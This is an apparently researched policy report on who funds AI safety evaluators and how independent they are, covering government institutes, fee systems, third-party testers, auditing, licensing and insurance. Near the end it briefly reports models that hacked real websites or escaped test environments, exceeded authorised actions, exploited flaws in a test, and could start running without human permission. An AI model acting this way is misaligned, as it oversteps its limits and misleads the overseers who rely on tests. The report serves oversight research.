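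The defenders' best argument is that a government agency would be too slow and could not hire the right people. Hassabis wants to update the tests about every three months, but an ordinary federal rule can take years. Google says its FARO could pay market salaries. Thomas doubts that Congress would let a civil servant earn $1 million. He would also bring in engineers on loan from developers, as INPO does. This keeps the regulator's expertise current, but the loaned engineers expect to return to the companies they examine.

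A self-regulator won't necessarily write rules quickly, either. Thomas concedes that, if left alone, it would do best to write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. It needs the threat of government rules to keep writing new ones, and the supervisor has to approve each new rule before it takes effect.

A regulator can pay well and take a private legal form without giving developers seats on its board. Thomas says self-regulatory organisations are the only bodies in which Congress has combined industry funding, special hiring rules and freedom from ordinary procedure. The PCAOB is a near exception. It charges listed companies a compulsory fee and can pay more than the civil service, but audit firms have no vote on its board. Congress could build an AI regulator the same way, with Thomas's levy replacing that fee.

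## Government AI institutes and fees from industry

Britain and the United States already have taxpayer-funded institutes that test advanced AI models. Developers do not fund these institutes, so they cannot cut the budgets. But developers decide whether the institutes see a model before its release, and they can offer the institutes' staff far higher pay.

### Two public budgets

Britain founded its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. It has about 100 employees and £360 million in government funding, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint from the New York Times. Its American counterpart, CAISI, was to receive about $10 million in 2026. The British sum appears to cover several years. If it covered six, it would be £60 million (about $80 million) a year, eight times the American budget.

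AISI pays its staff, apart from senior leaders, up to £145,000 a year. Many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some call a "tour of duty". The phrase suggests that they expect to leave. If so, developers could influence them as KPMG influenced an audit regulator's employee who wanted a job there. CAISI's whole budget would hire only ten engineers at Thomas's benchmark salary.

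### Who decides what the institutes can test

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI cannot legally compel a company to share a model. For its first few years, companies' goodwill was enough to give it access. In April 2026, when Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous to release publicly, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing.

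In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI new models until American agencies had tested them. An official said this was "because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic had already withheld a newer model, Mythos 5.1. The request also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the two companies had launched on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*).

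AISI regained access after 17 days. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) cites a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had reversed its decision.

British taxpayers funded AISI throughout those 17 days, but it still could not get access to the models. The Public Oversight Board had a similar problem when audit firms kept it waiting for documents. In AISI's case the pressure came from a foreign government, and nothing suggests that either company was punishing it for a bad result. But a developer that wanted to punish AISI could withhold its models in the same way.

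So far AISI's dependence has not stopped it from finding major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested. But it shares much of its research only with companies and certain government agencies, so outsiders cannot check whether it softens what it publishes.

British MPs want a law on access to AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the lack of statutory powers for such access as one of ten gaps in Britain's system. A month earlier, in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, the AI minister, Narayan (2026), had promised to "legislate wherever necessary". Britain might struggle to enforce a new law against an American company that had not yet released its model in Britain.

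American agencies also rely on cooperation. A June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government certain models 30 days before release, but it disclaims any power to license them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). In practice, a developer would find it harder to refuse the White House than to refuse AISI, as Anthropic's dispute over Fable 5 showed.

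### Nvidia's gift

On 14 October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British AI safety researchers $250 million worth of computing power, $50 million a year for five years. It is not giving them cash. Carrillo (2026), in *NVIDIA donates $250 million to AI safety research in UK*, names three recipients:

- the British Open-Ended Learning and Discovery Lab, which Imperial College London, Oxford and University College London founded
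- the Science of Fundamental AI Research Lab
- Imperial College London itself

AISI is not among them. The summary of Trend's *Nvidia fördert KI-Sicherheitsforschung in UK* (2026) says that Nvidia is supporting the institute, but the article itself says only that British experts will get the computing power. When Nvidia announced the gift, it did not say how the laboratories would divide it, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026).

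The gift is worth five times CAISI's budget each year, and it comes from a company that sells chips to the developers whose models the researchers may study. Indranil Bandyopadhyay, an analyst at Forrester, warned that researchers who work mainly with one company's tools may produce tests that reflect those tools. He wanted the government to insist on open publication (Koopman, 2026, *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*).

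The laboratories do not license models or fine anyone, so they cannot rule against Nvidia. Any influence Nvidia has would more likely be on which questions they study. The larger risk may come in 2031, when laboratories that have planned their work around free computing will need Nvidia to renew the gift.

### Clifford and Hogarth

Personal ties can also compromise a public body that takes no industry money. Matt Clifford, who wrote the British government's AI action plan, chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends taxpayers' money on high-risk science. In September 2026 he became Anthropic's managing director of international affairs and planned to keep the ARIA post.

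Officials had known since 31 July and had agreed safeguards with Clifford in August, under which he would take no part in decisions that could benefit Anthropic, according to a letter from the science minister (McDonald, 2026). Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, still saw a "clear conflict of interest". In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether ministers thought any conflict was too serious to manage in this way.

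Clifford decided to resign on 6 September, four days after the public learned of his new job. He said he did not want the job to distract from ARIA's work. According to *Matt Clifford quits ARIA* (Stan, 2026), the Guardian reported that senior MPs had forced him out. He was to stay until 6 November under stricter terms, which barred any new partnership between ARIA and Anthropic and required ARIA to report to the department every fortnight.

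There is no evidence that Clifford favoured Anthropic at ARIA, which funds research and does not test models for the government. But although the department had judged the overlap manageable, its arrangement collapsed within days of becoming public.

AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after joining the institute because it was a conflict of interest. Anthropic was valued at about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 its value was expected to reach $900 billion soon. At those valuations, a $10,000 stake would have grown to $2.25 million, ignoring dilution from new shares. Few public bodies can expect their officials to give up gains that large.

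### The drug companies' bargain

The closest precedent for a government body that charges the companies it tests is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. Companies and patients complained in the 1980s that its reviews took years. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to deadlines for its reviews.

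A company now pays about $4.7 million to apply for approval of a drug based on new clinical trials, whether or not the FDA approves it. It also pays an annual fee of more than $400,000 for each approved product. Annual fees supply 80% of planned fee revenue, and the FDA divides that amount among the products on the market, so approving one more drug mostly lowers the fee on each of the others.

The FDA aims to decide 90% of standard applications within ten months and 90% of priority ones within six. For drugs with a new active ingredient, these periods begin after a 60-day check of the application. If the FDA misses a deadline, the drug is not automatically approved.

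The FDA has come to depend on fees. Darrow, Avorn and Kesselheim (2020) found in *FDA Approval and Regulation of Pharmaceuticals, 1983-2018* that the fees rose from an average of $66 million a year in 1993–1997 to $820 million in 2013–2017. By 2018 they paid about 80% of the salaries of staff who review new drugs. Industry fees cover a little under half of the FDA's total budget.

To keep the fees from replacing taxes, Congress lets the FDA collect them only if Congress's own spending on drug review stays above a minimum. The law authorizing the fees expires every five years, next in September 2027, and before each renewal the FDA negotiates its deadlines and other commitments with the industry. Companies therefore help decide as a group how the agency works, although no company can withhold its fee over a ruling.

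Darrow and colleagues found that FDA reviews took more than three years in 1983 and less than one in 2017. Congress and the FDA created several faster routes to approval in that period, so the fees do not account for all of the drop.

*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that FDA approvals bunched in the weeks before a deadline, and that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. Their odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons were 5.5 times as high, and their odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning were 4.4 times as high. The first estimate is very imprecise, with a margin of error from 1.3 to 27.8, because safety withdrawals are rare.

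FDA officials replied in the same journal that the data contained errors and that their own analysis did not support the result. In 2012, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, by Carpenter and other colleagues, again linked approvals just before a deadline with more safety problems.

Faster approval also saves lives when a drug works. Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, estimated that faster access to medicines under the act saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the harm from drugs that were later withdrawn at no more than 56,000 years. By these estimates, the act did more good than harm, though they depend on economic assumptions about what patients gain from a new drug.

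If Carpenter and colleagues are right, the deadlines caused the harm. Congress could have imposed deadlines on an agency funded entirely by taxes. But companies accepted the fees because they expected faster decisions, and AI developers would probably want the same.

### Washington and Brussels

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which already houses CAISI, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law, so Congress has yet to decide who would pay for such a regulator. Congress normally funds federal agencies each year, and an agency needs its permission to keep and spend fees, as the FDA does.

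Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to the drug system, because a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Developers would lose sales while they waited for review, so they might prefer to pay for more reviewers. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards, so developers would have less reason to pay for faster evaluations.

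The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. If the regulator put five evaluators in each of six companies and spent $400,000 a year on each person, the evaluators alone would cost $12 million a year, more than CAISI's present budget.

Under the AI Act, the European Union's AI Office can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, which AISI cannot do. The office is part of the European Commission, so the EU budget pays for it. As adopted in 2024, the act set no annual fee on model developers to cover this work.

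The EU does charge the largest online platforms for supervision under the Digital Services Act, which caps each company's fee at 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta and TikTok challenged the first bills, and in September 2025 an EU court annulled them because the Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act. The court left the fees in force while the Commission corrected the mistake. A cap based on profit would work poorly for AI, because a developer that made a loss would pay nothing, however much testing its models needed.

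### Taxes, fees or gifts

Gifts are the weakest way to fund a public tester, because a developer could threaten to stop giving, just as a founder of SAFA could. Nvidia's computing power raises less concern because it goes to university researchers. If it had gone to AISI, a company with a stake in the results would have supplied part of the testing equipment. A tester could reasonably accept gifts for general research if it could still do its required tests without them.

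When taxes fund an AI institute, developers can't threaten to stop paying for it, but politicians control its budget. They may keep that budget small, as they did with CAISI's $10 million. An institute with so little money would probably cut long investigations of a single model first.

A statutory fee could raise more without adding to public spending. Suppose a tester needs $100 million a year and ten developers must pay, who together normally submit 20 models a year. The table compares a fee on each model with a mix like the FDA's, in which annual fees supply 80% of the revenue.

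| Fee system | Income from 20 models | Income from 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million for each model | $100 million | $60 million |
| $1 million for each model, plus $8 million a year from each developer | $100 million | $92 million |

The mixture protects the tester's income in a year with few applications and gives it less reason to want many of them. Having only ten payers would matter little, because none could keep selling models without paying. Congress or a supervising department could still cut the fee, as the SEC cut the audit board's.

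None of these options would have given AISI the models it lacked in September, even if they had raised another £100 million. AISI needed either a legal right of access or an American government willing to let developers cooperate.

Congress would also have to decide what happens if the government doesn't finish testing a model by the deadline. A drug company cannot sell a new medicine while the FDA is still reviewing it, even after a missed deadline. Under the American executive order, a developer can release its model after 30 days whether or not the government has finished testing. A fee tied to that deadline would pay for more testers, but a developer would lose nothing if the testers failed to finish.

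## Who pays third-party AI evaluators

Developers also let private organisations test some of their models before release. These third-party evaluators check, for example, whether a model can hack into computers or deceives the people using it. Their money comes from donors, governments and, in some cases, the developers whose models they test.

### Counting evaluations in 75 system cards

A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a preliminary study from 2026, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards to the organisation that ran it, then to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68% of the 519 evaluations themselves. Other organisations ran the remaining 166 or so, roughly two per system card.

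The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' reports, and some of them received money from developers they helped to evaluate. A small group of foundations, companies and governments supplied much of the funding. The study found that this concentration was significantly greater than chance alone would produce. If ten funders made 20 grants at random, for example, one funder would often make four or five of them, but 12 from a single funder would need another explanation.

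This result is less alarming than it may sound. Foundations differ in wealth and in how much they care about AI, so we wouldn't expect them to give at random. They also have no AI models of their own to protect. The danger is that several evaluators would shrink at once if a large funder changed its priorities.

The 68% is a fair description of what developers report but a poor measure of how much outside testing takes place. The study could count only what developers, evaluators and funders disclose. Developers choose which results to feature in their system cards, as Leicht points out in *The AI Eval Political Economy*. Many outside evaluations never appear there. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, which covers subjects such as bias and privacy, examined 248 third-party sources alongside 186 reports that developers published with their models. A simple count also gives a quick multiple-choice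 test the same weight as weeks of expert work.

### What evaluators accept

The best-known evaluators disagree about taking developers' money. METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, has never accepted funding from AI companies. It relies on donations, including from Britain's AISI, and earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's founder once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that it would accept donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. According to METR's *Why donate?*, it can no longer take donations that employees of frontier developers make or direct.

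Apollo Research, which tests whether models secretly pursue their own goals, thinks evaluators should charge for their work. Under *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), whoever commissions an evaluation normally pays Apollo a market fee, which cannot depend on the result. Apollo refuses grants and investments from organisations it evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a developer take no part in evaluating it.

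Apollo Research (2026) announced in January that it was leaving its non-profit sponsor to become a public benefit corporation, a company with a social purpose in its charter. It raised money from investors to build software that monitors AI coding agents, and it planned to offer this first to companies that develop or use the most advanced agents. Apollo could therefore end up evaluating a developer that also buys its software. Auditors in other industries tend to be more lenient with clients that also buy other products or services from them. Apollo reserved one of its three board seats for a director who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission first, but the other two directors can outvote that one.

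Irregular, a commercial tester, runs cybersecurity evaluations for OpenAI and other developers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company offers compensation to all its outside assessors, though some decline. OpenAI pays in cash or by subsidising use of its models, and never makes payment depend on the results. But it gave no sums, so outsiders can't tell how much any tester would lose if OpenAI stopped hiring it.

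An evaluator that refuses cash may still need free use of the models. METR relies on what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers, who measure and charge for model use in tokens. It uses them for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes wrote that several developers have given METR continuing access even when it was not evaluating their models. METR would otherwise have to pay for this use, so providing it free gives developers some of the influence that a cash grant would.

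Free or subsidised computing can also affect an evaluation's result. When AISI raised the limit in a hacking test from 10 million tokens to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the higher limit, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). A small allowance could therefore make a dangerous model look safer than it is, and a developer that supplies the allowance could cause this without asking anyone to change the report. None of these sources describes a developer doing so. OpenAI recommends that evaluators publish the computing budget they used, which would make this easier to detect.

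Foundation grants make evaluators dependent on foundations rather than developers. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving to Epoch, a non-profit that studies AI progress. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation also gave Apollo startup funding (Open Philanthropy's *Apollo Research — Startup Funding*). The foundation's co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The newsletter treats this connection as a serious entanglement. The connection is a reason for the foundation to disclose its ties, but weak evidence of influence over any evaluation.

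Developers can also compete with evaluators for staff. Barnes wrote that METR's fundraising limited its hiring, especially as pay at AI companies rose sharply. Evaluators who hope to join a developer face the same temptation to go easy on a future employer as inspectors in other industries. People who leave a developer to become evaluators may still hold shares in it that they cannot sell immediately. Apollo's rule on financial interests covers such shares, but its four published conflict-of-interest rules do not cover later jobs at a developer.

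### Access without payment

METR does not depend on developers' cash, but it still did not control its largest assessment. In February and March 2026 it studied whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and to private information about how the company used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start small operations of this kind but could not make them hard to stop.

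METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms on which companies took part. Until a company approved the use of its private information, it could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part. Companies could also remove private details, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing information mattered a lot to its conclusions. METR first sent each company a private report, then a draft of the public report a week before publication.

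The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on some earlier agreements. But METR acknowledged that its need for good relations had shaped the project. It objected only to the more serious removals, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither easy to defend nor very relevant. METR stands by its conclusions, but this is unusually direct evidence that staff softened their work in advance, without any company having to threaten or pay METR.

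A developer can also refuse access altogether. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that OpenAI's safety framework promises outside evaluation only if the company decides a model needs deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI can therefore avoid an awkward evaluator by not commissioning an outside evaluation.

Some contracts also restrict what evaluators can publish. According to excerpts that OpenAI released, assessors need written approval before publishing research from the work, and both the contract terms and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. That is a legitimate purpose, but requiring approval also lets a company delay a report.

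Evaluators that work mostly from public information have less to lose if a developer cuts them off. Buck, in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, wrote that losing official relations with developers would be "by no means an existential threat" to Redwood, an AI safety research group. But such evaluators see less, and they must decide how to rate a company that reveals little. If they make their best guess, a company with poor safety benefits from keeping quiet, but if they assume the worst, the company's staff may dismiss the rating, as some at Google DeepMind did when the AI Lab Watch project marked the company down for saying little about its security.

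### Pooled money

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' trade body, already has a shared fund for safety research, the AI Safety Fund, which developers and philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a round in which reviewers chose from over 100 proposals. SecureBio won a grant for tests of whether AI agents could carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. OpenAI has also used SecureBio's virology test to assess its models, so developers were helping to fund an organisation whose tests they rely on.

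A shared fund makes an evaluator less dependent on any single developer. But the AI Safety Fund pays for research and does not assign an evaluator to each new model, so a developer can still choose whose tests to use, and whether to use any.

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposed a larger AI Assessment Fund that would choose the evaluators as well as pay them. The Forum would provide the initial money, and an independent non-profit would run the fund. Each company might then contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would set standards for evaluators and replace each company's evaluator after a fixed period. Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel.

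This plan comes closest to the system that made pollution audits more honest in Gujarat, because developers would no longer control who evaluates them or how the evaluators are paid. It lacks the repeat checks and accuracy bonuses from that experiment. The fund could afford repeat checks. With $100 million for testing, it could spend about $83 million on the first round and $17 million on repeating a fifth of the tests at full cost. The second team would need almost the same version of the model and a full record of the first test. Results would still vary somewhat, because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

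The fund would rely on voluntary contributions from a few large payers, which is its main weakness. Capital spending is also an awkward basis for contributions, because a developer that rents its computers has little of it. Koivula and Tlaie say that evaluators must have sufficient access, but a voluntary fund could not compel developers to provide it. Even an evaluator that the fund chose and paid would need a developer's permission to see an unreleased model.

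### An overseer for AI auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that private auditors examine the whole company as well as its models. They would check whether a developer's safety claims are true, how it makes decisions and how well it protects its models from theft. The plan has four levels of assurance. The first, a limited audit of one system, matches the best current practice. The second, the near-term goal for the leading developers, would give auditors more private information and cover risks across the company. At the fourth, which is not yet feasible, auditors would monitor a company continuously and could rule out serious deception.

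The auditors would also need oversight. The proposal calls for them to disclose their financial relationships and use standard contract terms, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor. Staff would have to wait before moving between auditors and developers. Companies could correct factual errors, and their boards would receive the full report, while the public might get a summary. The coauthors include staff of METR, Apollo and UL Solutions, the commercial testing company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories. Their experience is useful, but their organisations could gain work from new demand for audits.

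The paper does not settle who should pay, but it says researchers should urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. If developers kept paying, the system would resemble American financial auditing under the PCAOB. The evidence on the PCAOB and on the repeat checks in Gujarat suggests an overseer could do some good without changing who pays, but it would need the power to see the evidence, repeat tests and punish bad auditors.

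Illinois will let large AI developers hire their own auditors. Its SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent audits from January 2028 and publish summaries, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The bill's text, as given in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), requires a developer to "annually retain a third party", so the developer can hire a different auditor the next year. Google's proposed national regulator would also let developers hire their auditors.

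### Licensed verifiers or insurers

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July 2026, would make the largest developers hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a smaller experiment, which lets the state approve up to five verifiers. Their certificates would help a developer in court but would not fully protect it from liability.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that such licences would create a profession outside the developers. They point out that the public learned of several recent hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. Freedman runs Fathom, which has turned the licensing idea into model legislation.

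Weil agrees that private experts should do the work but objects to developers choosing and paying them. A verifier that depends on repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit rating agencies did. Supporters reply that the government could revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Weil answers that a government able to recognise leniency would hardly need the verifiers. That overstates how hard leniency is to recognise, because an agency can check a sample of the verifiers' work with far fewer experts than it would need to test every model itself.

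Weil would instead require developers to buy liability insurance. The government would set the minimum cover and make sure insurers could pay claims. The insurer would employ its own specialists or hire an outside evaluator, and it could require safety improvements as a condition of cover. Policies would last a year. A new frontier training run or a decision to release a model's weights would trigger another assessment.

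An insurer that hired an evaluator would want an accurate estimate of the risk. Suppose the insurer promises to pay $5 billion if a developer's AI causes a certain kind of disaster. If the evaluator puts the chance at 1% a year, the insurer needs $50 million a year in premiums to cover the risk, before its other costs. If the true chance is 2%, it needs $100 million, so the lenient evaluation loses it $50 million a year on average.

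The incentive works less well when disasters are rare. An insurer could undercharge for decades before having to pay, and a developer could choose whichever insurer scrutinized it least. For losses beyond what an insurer can pay, Weil suggests sharing the cost among all frontier developers, as American nuclear operators do after an accident, or having the government cover part of it. Insurers would also have to disclose their risk assessments and bear liability for false ones.

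Freedman and Hadfield think verification has to come before insurance, because insurers have no trusted outside evidence for pricing catastrophic risks. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had records of losses, and charged more where they were uncertain. Both could be right about different risks. An insurer can probably price ordinary damage from a faulty AI agent, but a high premium for an unprecedented disaster may be little more than a guess.

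The table compares the proposals with current practice.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results first | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current private evaluations | Usually the developer | Developer, donors or both | Often the developer | The developer, by withholding the model |
| AI Safety Fund | Reviewers choose research projects | Developers and philanthropies | Not stated | The fund, by ending its grants |
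| AI Assessment Fund | The fund | Mostly developers, through the fund | Not stated | A developer, by refusing access |
| Frontier AI Auditing | Not settled, but with limits on shopping around | Not settled | The developer may correct errors | Not settled |
| Licensed verifiers | The developer, from a licensed group | The developer | Not stated | The developer, by switching to another verifier |
| Compulsory insurance | The insurer | The developer, through its premium | The insurer | The developer, by changing insurer |

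Only the Assessment Fund and compulsory insurance would take the choice of evaluator away from the developer. Insurance would do this less completely, because the developer would still choose the insurer. Neither plan would by itself guarantee access to the developer's systems, but an insurer could withhold cover until the developer granted it, and a developer that could not legally operate without insurance would find it hard to refuse.

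### Why developers want to choose

Developers worry about security. An evaluator may handle an unreleased model with its safeguards switched off, and a mistake can harm outsiders. In July 2026 the evaluator Irregular told an OpenAI model that it had no internet access during a hacking exercise, but a configuration error had left it connected. OpenAI (2026) reported that the model broke into a real website with the same name as the exercise's fictional target. AISI found 19 incidents in its own tests that month in which models went beyond what it had authorised. Two of those incidents involved an OpenAI model.

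These accidents justify strict security rules, but they are a weaker reason to let developers pick their evaluators. OpenAI had chosen Irregular, and OpenAI's models also escaped from the company's own test environment that month and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A central fund could require the same security standards from every evaluator it employed. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality for sensitive material, including information about METR's funding and relationships with developers. This protects developers' secrets but may also keep some of METR's arrangements from the public.

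Sometimes an evaluator and a developer can each keep secrets from the other. In a pilot between Google and AVERI, the auditing institute that Brundage runs, Google could not see the evaluator's test questions. Hiding the questions prevents a developer from preparing a model for them, but Google still had to agree to take part.

Expertise is a stronger argument for now. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) says that few outside organisations can do rigorous, secure work, and that developers' own teams know their systems best. Testing an agent is easy to get wrong. METR first estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours after METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited flaws in the test.

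But METR, an outside evaluator, did that work. A developer can explain how its model works without choosing who tests it. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from Oxford, proposes identifying capable and suitable organisations before deciding who should develop a test. An independent body could use a list of such organisations to assign evaluators. With only a handful of qualified organisations, however, each would soon return to the same developers, so rotating them would protect their independence less than rotation does among hundreds of audit firms.

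Evaluators need to work quickly because developers release new models every few months. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, AISI found a way around the model's safeguards against helping hackers. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own tests confirmed this. AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Because of OpenAI's timetable, the public had to take its word that the fix worked, even though AISI was a capable tester that OpenAI did not pay.

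Evaluators could avoid some of this rush by working inside a company between releases. In November 2026 Apollo Research described a pilot with OpenAI in which six evaluators would spend four months covering training, testing and the company's internal use of its models, and would publish reports. They would already know the systems when a new model was ready. But long stays might make them more lenient, as return visits seemed to do with factory auditors. Replacing the evaluators one or two at a time would limit this familiarity without the whole team having to start again.
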